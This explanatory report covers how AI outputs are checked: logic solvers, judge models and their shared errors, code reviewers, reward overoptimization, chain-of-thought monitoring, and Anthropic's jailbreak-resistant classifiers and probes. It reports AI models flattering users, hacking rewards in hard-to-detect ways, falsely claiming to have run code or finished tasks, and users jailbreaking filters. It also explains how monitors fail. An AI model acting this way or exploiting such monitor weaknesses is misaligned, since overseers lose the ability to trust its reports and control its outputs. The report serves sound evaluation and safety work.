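This version doesn't cover opened goods, so the solver now classifies the chatbot's promise to refund the opened kettle as undetermined instead of contradictory. A shop that blocks only contradictions would let the promise through. A sample question about an opened box would reveal the mistake. Other gaps are harder to foresee. The shop may not have decided whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery, or whether a torn outer carton counts as opened. The solver also treats the customer's account as true.

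AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" when it made the product generally available, in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the 99% in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The figure is AWS's own, and "up to" makes it a best case. To estimate how many wrong promises get through, a shop would need the miss rate, which is a different measure. AWS also advertises mathematical rigour, but that rigour covers only the formulas the solver receives.

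### Comparing a claim with a record

A script can check many claims simply by looking up a record. If a chatbot tells a customer that her parcel left the warehouse on 3 May, a script can find the order in the database and compare the dates. A match proves only that the database contains that date, and the parcel may still be in the warehouse if a clerk entered the wrong date.

To check a quotation, the script can search the cited document for the exact words. This catches invented quotations but not misleading ones, such as "the drug is safe" taken from the sentence "We cannot conclude that the drug is safe". Paraphrases are harder to check because somebody has to decide whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. AWS lists "contextual grounding checks", which compare an answer with source text, as a separate feature from its logic checks.

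Much of the earlier rubric for an agent's test reports is a record check. The record, here the transcript, has to come from the software that runs the agent's commands. If the agent writes the record itself, the script only compares one of the agent's claims with another.

### Behaviour without a test of this kind

Much of what developers want from a model cannot be checked against an expected result, a formal statement or a record. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, for example, it could flatter a user without saying anything false. A database lookup would find no error in "It takes real courage to leave your job for this", because the problem is the reply's tone and what it leaves out about the risks.

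Sound advice is no easier to test. A person may lose money after following good advice or make money after following bad advice, so the outcome is weak evidence of the advice's quality, even when the developer learns of it. The quality also depends on what the person said about their savings, health or family, and on whether the model should have asked for more. A solver could check a policy such as "be frank about weak business plans" only if "frank" and "weak" were each defined by a formula. According to *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), an AWS article republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, automated reasoning checks cannot handle ambiguous situations and do not suit subjective decisions that need human judgement.

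Hsu, a researcher at OpenAI, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models were very good at tasks that are easy to verify, such as problems with one correct numerical answer. She said the work people want help with is less clear-cut, and an answer may be mostly right with some errors. For GDPVal, a set of tasks written by professionals in various fields, OpenAI uses trained reviewers to grade each solution as a whole, an approach it calls resource-intensive.

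## Models that judge other models' answers

Developers often use judge models to evaluate open-ended answers that no script can check. A judge's verdict is unreliable if the judge misreads the answer, and the judge may misread it in the same way as the model that wrote it.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job to sell candles, and the chatbot replies that following a dream takes real courage. To check the reply, the developer's software builds a prompt for the judge model from instructions, the conversation and a rubric with criteria such as "the reply names at least one serious risk of the plan". The prompt also specifies the form of the verdict, such as "met" or "not met" for each criterion, so that a program can read it.

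The judge usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Here it might write that the reply praises the user and never mentions income, then give the verdict "not met". A developer can also skip the reasoning and use the probability the judge assigns to each permitted verdict, which gives a score instead of a yes or no.

Finally, software combines the verdicts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion has a weight that is hidden from the judge. Some criteria describe faults, so an answer that meets them loses points. The developer may also run the same judge several times or use several judges.

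A developer can also ask the judge for one overall score instead of using a rubric, or show it two answers and ask which is better. Comparisons avoid the problem of one judge's 7 being another's 5, but the order of the answers can affect the result. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families (which anyone can download) compare answers to 194 prompts, and showed every pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases, mostly because the judges tended to pick whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This cancels the advantage of coming first, but it also discards any real preference the judge had.

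### Critics and code reviewers

A critic is a judge model that writes specific objections for a person to check. OpenAI built an early one, CriticGPT, to help the contractors who graded ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes its training. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug. They could test bugs on a critic model, and OpenAI asked them to choose ones that it missed at least once in three attempts.

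The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Without a known bug, the contractors would have struggled to tell a critique that found the real problem from one that only sounded convincing.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each item. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist than contractors did. Contractors who started from its critique and edited it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

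OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in an answer, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor disagreed that strongly with a "flawless" rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had flagged a problem.

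CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can open the rest of a project and run its code. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5, this access helped the reviewer find more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

OpenAI deliberately lets the reviewer miss some bugs so that more of its comments are correct, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

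P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is the loss that a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the effort of checking it, and C_false alarm is the further harm if it is wrong. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes 5 minutes, and a wrong one causes another 10 minutes of distraction. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its expected value in minutes is 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 21%. If a comment about a typo would save only one minute, the 5-minute check makes it a net loss of four minutes, even if the comment is certain to be correct.

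A checker used in training can be stricter than a deployed reviewer, since no engineer has to read its false alarms. It can also use information about the task that the deployed reviewer lacks. OpenAI therefore trains the two separately.

OpenAI reports that authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. In October 2025 the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside the company. None of these figures measures how many bugs it misses. OpenAI tested the reviewer on known bugs, but that test excludes bugs nobody had found. The company also warns that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

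### The value of several judges

If one judge makes mistakes, a developer can require several to approve an output before releasing it. Let b be the share of outputs that are bad, F the chance that a bad output passes and G the chance that a good one passes. Bad outputs that pass then make up bF of all outputs, and good ones that pass make up (1 − b)G, so the bad share of what the developer releases is:

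bF / (bF + (1 − b)G)

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, give F and G for a rule that requires at least k approvals from n judges. If each judge independently approves a bad output with probability a, then:

F = Σ C(n, i) · aⁱ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of n. G has the same form, with a replaced by the probability of approving a good output.

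Suppose a developer has 1,000 outputs, 100 of them bad, and a judge that approves 20% of bad outputs and 90% of good ones. The judge passes 20 bad outputs and 810 good ones, so 2.4% of the released outputs are bad. If three such judges must all approve an output and their errors are independent, they pass only 0.8% of bad outputs (0.2³) and 72.9% of good ones (0.9³). The bad share of released outputs falls to about 0.12%, but the developer also rejects 27% of the good outputs.

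Suppose that every judge approves the same 5% of bad outputs. To approve 20% of bad outputs overall, each judge must then approve about 15.8% of the rest, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.2. With three unanimous judges, F becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³, or about 0.054. That is nearly seven times the F of three independent judges, even though each judge is as accurate as before.

| Rule | Bad outputs released, of 100 | Good outputs released, of 900 | Bad share of releases |
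|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Two of three, independent | 10.4 | 874.8 | 1.2% |
| Three of three, independent | 0.8 | 656.1 | 0.12% |
| Three of three, 5% of bad outputs fool all | 5.4 | 656.1 | 0.8% |
| Ten of ten, 5% of bad outputs fool all | 5.0 | 313.8 | 1.6% |

In the last two rows, F cannot fall below 0.05, so going from three judges to ten barely reduces the number of bad outputs accepted. The additional judges keep rejecting good outputs, so the share of accepted outputs that are bad doubles.

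Watts and Sokol tested the formula by calling a single model repeatedly, generating a new answer whenever too few of six checks approved the previous one. In one task, GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer to a mathematics problem 62% of the time after a user insisted on a plausible but wrong solution. With the checks in place, 15.6% of approved answers were wrong, close to the 15.5% the formula predicted. That prediction matches a threshold of three approvals, although the paper states a threshold of four. In the other task, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret, and 3.2% of approved answers failed, compared with a predicted 2.2%.

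The formula tends to be too optimistic because it treats all bad answers as equally likely to pass. Some are more convincing than others, and as the checks get stricter, these make up a growing share of what passes. A second estimate, which gave each sampled answer its own approval rate, predicted 4.2% for the password task. Watts and Sokol also calculate that their method could reach one failure in a trillion, at a cost that the second estimate puts at 109 to 160 times that of unchecked answers. That calculation extrapolates from at most 100 sampled answers per task, and a single kind of bad answer that every check approves would invalidate it.

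### Evidence that judges share errors

Several recent studies have measured how often judges are wrong about the same items. They use the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always make mistakes on the same items. From the average correlation between n judges, the studies calculate an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel's effective size is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be as precise as the panel's. As a developer adds judges, the effective size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors.

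Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that the human majority rejected.

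Current models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges, with these results:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
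| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but their mistakes coincided more than those of the three Gemini models, all from Google. The leading models all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The worked example above assumed that 5% of outputs fool every judge, which produces a correlation of about 0.21 between verdicts on bad outputs. That assumption was not pessimistic compared with these measurements.

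The table also shows that a larger effective number does not guarantee better verdicts. The three leading models beat the full panel on RewardBench, because most of the panel's other judges were much weaker. On a second test set, about the safety of answers, the full panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

Shared errors also make comparisons between models look more certain than they are. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, a developer might treat the result as 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues did this with ten open-weight judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, they found a statistically significant winner, but the difference was no longer significant when they counted each pair only once.

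Models often give the same wrong answer to a factual question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark that mistake as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for this reason, judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider.

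### Judges and their own answers

Many studies have found that a judge gives higher marks to its own answers, or to those of related models, than they deserve. This self-preference is hard to measure because a good model's answers may really be better. Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers can mislead. Judges from the Qwen family supported Qwen's answers far more than other answers, but other judges also favored Qwen's answers, which were the strongest in the test. It is fairer to compare how different judges rate the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The Yi family looked unbiased by the first measure because its answers were weak, but the second measure showed the same difference.

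Judges gave answers from their own model family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, even though no judge graded its own answers. Familiarity may partly explain this. Judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the statistical effect by 61%.

Two of the three judges in *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientists' requests to AI agents, were also among the models tested. Such a judge's self-preference is the lead it gives its own runs over other models' runs, minus the lead the other judges give them. Grok 4.5's self-preference was a negligible 0.11 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.83, about twice the gap between first and second place. GPT-5.6 Sol was otherwise the strictest of the three judges.

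Even with a precise rubric, a model may judge its own answers too leniently, a tendency called self-preference. Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passes a particular test, so they knew when a judge was wrong. GPT-5 passed its own faulty code about 20 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. This need not involve favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a task while writing the code may well misunderstand it again while judging. Polling five judges from different model families reduced self-preference on another benchmark but did not remove it. On HealthBench, whose criteria leave more to judgement, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

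*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, also found that all eight judges it tested favoured their own answers. Removing the rubric made no difference for seven of them. The judges were not told who had written each answer, so they may have favoured a familiar style without recognising their own work.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), however, found no visible self-preference when judges followed a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. That test had only one model per family, so a real difference in quality could have hidden a bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models had no detectable preference for their own text over other models' text. It also cites a study of 20 judges comparing answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers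 and nine favoured the other model's.

These findings are consistent if self-preference varies with the judge and the task. A developer therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, and has to measure it for the particular judge and model. Self-preference does not always change the conclusion. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, judges were slightly more lenient towards models from their own family, but correcting for this barely changed the comparison between models.

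### Asking a model to check its own work

The easiest model to use as a judge is the one that did the work. A developer can ask it a follow-up question in the same conversation or give it the work to review in a new one.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) found that asking a model follow-up questions was a weaker way to detect its misconduct than giving the transcript to a stronger outside model. The misconduct included flattery, cheating on coding tasks and false claims to have run code. In one conversation, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run code, and repeated the claim when asked about it. The study scored each method by the chance that it would rate a random bad transcript as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5. Asking the model directly scored 0.776, while using the outside model scored 0.828.

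The researchers then trained Qwen to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, as an observer describing the assistant in the third person. The observer scored 0.907. Larger models trained on the same data scored much lower, at 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests the observer used information inside Qwen that a transcript doesn't contain. When the researchers let the observer reason before answering, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as the outside model GLM-5.3. The evidence covers only one model, and the test for cheating on code had just 40 items.

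A model may also misjudge whether it has succeeded because nobody has told it what counts as success. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had the model GLM-5.2 play a text adventure and decide when its quest was finished. The game ended automatically when the model succeeded, so any claim to have completed the quest was false. With the winning condition hidden, 18 of 59 games ended in a false claim. After Bronder added one sentence explaining how to win, none of 58 did. This was one model in one game, but a developer can easily try the same change.

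The choice of verdicts also affected the results. When GLM-5.2 could declare the quest only "complete" or "unreachable", it made one of those claims in 38 of 40 games. When "incomplete" was added as a third option, it made one of the original two claims in 7.

A model can catch mistakes in a new conversation that it missed in the first. Bronder used separate sessions of Claude Fable 5 to audit the work of the project's lead analyst, a model from the same family. The lead analyst had read only part of the record and claimed that a comparison condition was free of a certain distortion. One audit overturned this claim after a scan of every turn found the distortion. A second reading by the same model can correct this kind of oversight, but it is less likely to correct a false belief that the model holds in every session.

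OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by that model, compared with 53% on human-written code. In another test, giving the reviewer less time to think hurt its performance more on model-written code. OpenAI concludes that reviews have not become meaningfully weaker so far, but acknowledges it has no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

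### The strongest judge or a different one

The argument for using the strongest judge is that it makes fewer mistakes. In two of Kohli's three tests, the best single judge was more accurate than the nine-judge panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, and in the third it was almost equal. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges of different sizes and found that larger ones tended to show less self-preference. Kohli also cites a theoretical result that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

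The strongest available judge is often the model being tested or a close relative, so its mistakes are the most likely to match the tested model's. A different judge may catch some of the mistakes in the answers, but it must differ in more than its developer. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the error correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, almost the same as within the Gemini family. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

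Suppose a strong judge approves 10% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones, and the developer wants to add a second judge whose approval is also required. If the two judges make an error at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both make it is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). With a second strong judge that has the same error rates and a correlation of 0.56, both judges would approve about 6.0% of bad outputs. With a weaker judge that is wrong 30% of the time but has a correlation of 0.07, both would approve about 4.0%.

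The weaker judge would also reject many more good outputs. The two strong judges together would reject 14% of good outputs, and the mixed pair would reject 36%. If a tenth of all outputs are bad, about 0.8% of released outputs would be bad with two strong judges, 0.7% with the mixed pair, and 1.2% with one strong judge. The mixed pair makes sense when a miss would be very harmful and rejected work is easy to replace, but otherwise its small improvement is hard to justify.

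When an answer can be tested or checked against records, combining that check with a strong judge is more promising than adding another judge, because running code, for example, doesn't depend on the judge's mistaken assumptions. For other answers, the developer needs a set of examples with trusted labels, including bad answers from the model being checked. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a set to estimate each judge's accuracy and to find the mistakes that judges share.

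### Training on a judge's verdicts

When a judge's verdicts supply the reward in training, an error that the judge misses can go from rare to frequent.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones, trained on its labels, supplied the reward. The researchers could then compare the score that training was raising with the one that was supposed to matter. For reinforcement learning, the second score followed the law:

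R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement in the score that matters. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The positive constants α and β depend on the reward model. R rises with d early in training and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the derivative, α − β − β ln d, is zero. More training beyond that point makes the model worse, and the improvement is gone at e times that distance. If α is 3 and β is 1, R peaks at d ≈ 7.4 and returns to zero at d ≈ 20.

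The smaller reward model's score can keep rising after the answers start getting worse, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the decline. The developer also needs a measure that isn't used in training, such as regular human ratings. The 2022 experiments used a model in place of human raters, and their constants don't transfer to today's systems, so developers can't use the law to decide when to stop training.

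The same problem has since appeared in larger systems. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, agents found more complex and harder-to-detect ways to earn reward without doing the task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy a code checker may write overly cautious or stylised code. Requiring several judges to agree on each training example doesn't remove the danger, because an error they all share will still pass.

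OpenAI's policy is that the judges that supply the reward in training should not grade the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. If the reward depended on the reasoning, a model could score better by leaving out an incriminating sentence without changing its behavior.

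OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally broke this policy by letting judges see the chain of thought in some of the training of several recent models. It discovered this when it built a system to detect such cases and ran it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small, because seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the judge's scores, and the models' reasoning remained about as useful for monitoring as before.

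Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident had raised. The tests could still have missed a rare effect. For example, if a model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand affected attempts, and the judge had marked down those attempts each time, training might have removed the remarks without changing the overall measurements. The reviewer also noted that the conclusion depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which did not publish all its evidence.

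Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

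## Filters on live conversations

A filter checks every live conversation, unlike a judge model that grades test answers, so it has to use little compute on each one. Almost all of these conversations are harmless, so the filter must also rarely flag an acceptable reply.

Models also refuse many dangerous requests without a filter, because their developers train them to. But users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around this training, so developers add filters as a separate barrier. Anthropic lets programmers see whether the model or a filter refused a request, and which filter it was.

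Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its filters, the Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to keep its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### How Anthropic built the first version

These filters judge content against a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed categories, the classifier would refuse far more harmless questions.

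Anthropic turned the list into training examples in four steps:

1. A model without safety training wrote questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model discarded any examples in which the first had refused.
3. Software translated and paraphrased the rest, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model invented further attacks, and contractors supplied ordinary harmless questions.

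To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add a category, generate more examples and retrain. Outside experts can help write the standard. The US National Nuclear Security Administration drew up a list of warning signs for a nuclear filter, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In tests on synthetic prompts, that filter caught 94.8% of nuclear-weapons queries and raised no false alarms, but real traffic is much more varied.

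The weapons filter had two classifiers, one that read the user's message and one that read the reply as the model produced it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and the system cut the reply off as soon as the estimate passed a threshold. Each training example had one label for the whole reply, so the classifier had to learn to predict that label from every partial reply. Late in training, Anthropic scored the classifier on its highest estimate so far instead of its latest one, because the system cannot undo a cutoff.

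The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within fixed limits on false alarms in test conversations.

### How the first version performed

Sharma and colleagues tested an early prototype by offering human attackers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of their forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a central estimate of 4,720 hours. Nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

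An improved version, which ran on smaller models and had a longer list of allowed content, raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals. Both figures are for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list, the false alarm rate was about 1.74%. They tested this version only with automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% without the filter to less than 5% with it.

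In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a chemical-weapons filter for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past the filter on at least one of eight questions and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past it on all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader helped the attackers by showing whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

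Judge models graded these contests using rubrics, and they made mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful attackers of the prototype had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than the filter. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault. The classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the surrounding program kept sending text to the user.

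### Judging the whole exchange

Some replies look dangerous only when read alongside the message they answer. The first version's output classifier did not receive the user's message, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the reply together with the conversation so far. This exchange classifier needed 50% more compute to run because a larger model now had to check the replies.

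To reduce the compute required, the researchers split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which uses more compute and determines whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage only leads to a second check, so developers can set the first stage's threshold low. In the first design of this kind, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

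*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's models, traces the idea of layered filters to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. OpenAI also uses a layered system, whose first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology.

The second stage cannot catch dangerous exchanges that the first stage misses. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of dangerous exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives. Together they catch 93.1%, and a perfect second stage would raise that only to 98%.

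### Activation probes

In the final design, the first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal state instead of its text. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe turns them into a single estimate:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for the current token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the sum w·h + b into a number between 0 and 1, which the developer treats as the probability that the exchange is harmful. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the guarded model unchanged.

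A probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed h to write its reply. Cunningham and colleagues report that a probe that reads all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

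To train a probe, a developer needs labelled exchanges and access to the model's activations, so a customer who sees only the model's text can't build one. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange may open with a paragraph that could just as well begin a harmless one. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score such an opening at about 0.5.

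Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe itself found suspicious. If zₜ is the value of w·h + b averaged over the 16 tokens up to token t, the weight of that token is:

e^(zₜ) / Σ e^(zₛ), summed over all tokens s in the exchange

A token with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for rating the harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. The averaging keeps one odd token from stopping a reply.

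On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless science questions. The two worked better together than either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Because the attempts were recordings, attackers could not adapt to the probe.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was built to read, so an update to that model can make the probe unreliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) re-tested unchanged probes under 12 update conditions and suggests trying recalibration, which takes fewer resources, before full retraining. A probe may also have learned the wrong thing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a probe that separates two groups of examples almost perfectly may not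 be detecting malicious content. If all the harmful training examples were unusually long, for instance, the probe might have learned to detect length.

### How the successor performed

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

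Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found no universal jailbreak. They did find one high-risk vulnerability, defined as a method that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half an unguarded model's detail. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | Filter's computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
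|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to the new system's 0.05%. But the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two designs in between refused even less. The probe's clearest benefit is that it needs little compute.

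The evidence for greater security is weaker because the counts are small. At the rate found for the two-stage design without a probe, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two vulnerabilities, so finding one does not show an improvement over that design. The contests also differed in their questions and rewards. A contest can also miss vulnerabilities that more capable attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without a probe, but experts outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

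All these results are Anthropic's own. British and American government institutes also attacked versions of the system, but the paper does not report their results separately.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has run a check after each reply in which Claude assesses the conversation and can flag it for later review. The check doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on the model Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, so it leaves out any harmful conversations that both miss.

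### How much harmless content to block

A developer can make a filter stricter by moving the threshold or widening the forbidden categories. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately began with a very broad biology filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that soon after the launch in June 2026, a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" and the system passed the question to a less capable model.

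Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the biology categories with expert advice, generated new training examples and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests now go to the weaker model. This drop doesn't measure accuracy, because the company changed the standard and the classifier at the same time. Anthropic says it confirmed that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers gain little from the change.

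Some decisions depend on facts that the conversation doesn't contain. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Testing a company's defences by breaking into its network is high-risk dual use. It is a crime unless the company has agreed to it, and a filter can't tell from the request alone whether the company has. Fable 5's filters are meant to block all high-risk dual-use requests until Anthropic has better ways to establish who is asking. They also block many low-risk ones as a safety margin.

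### Traffic that bypasses the filter

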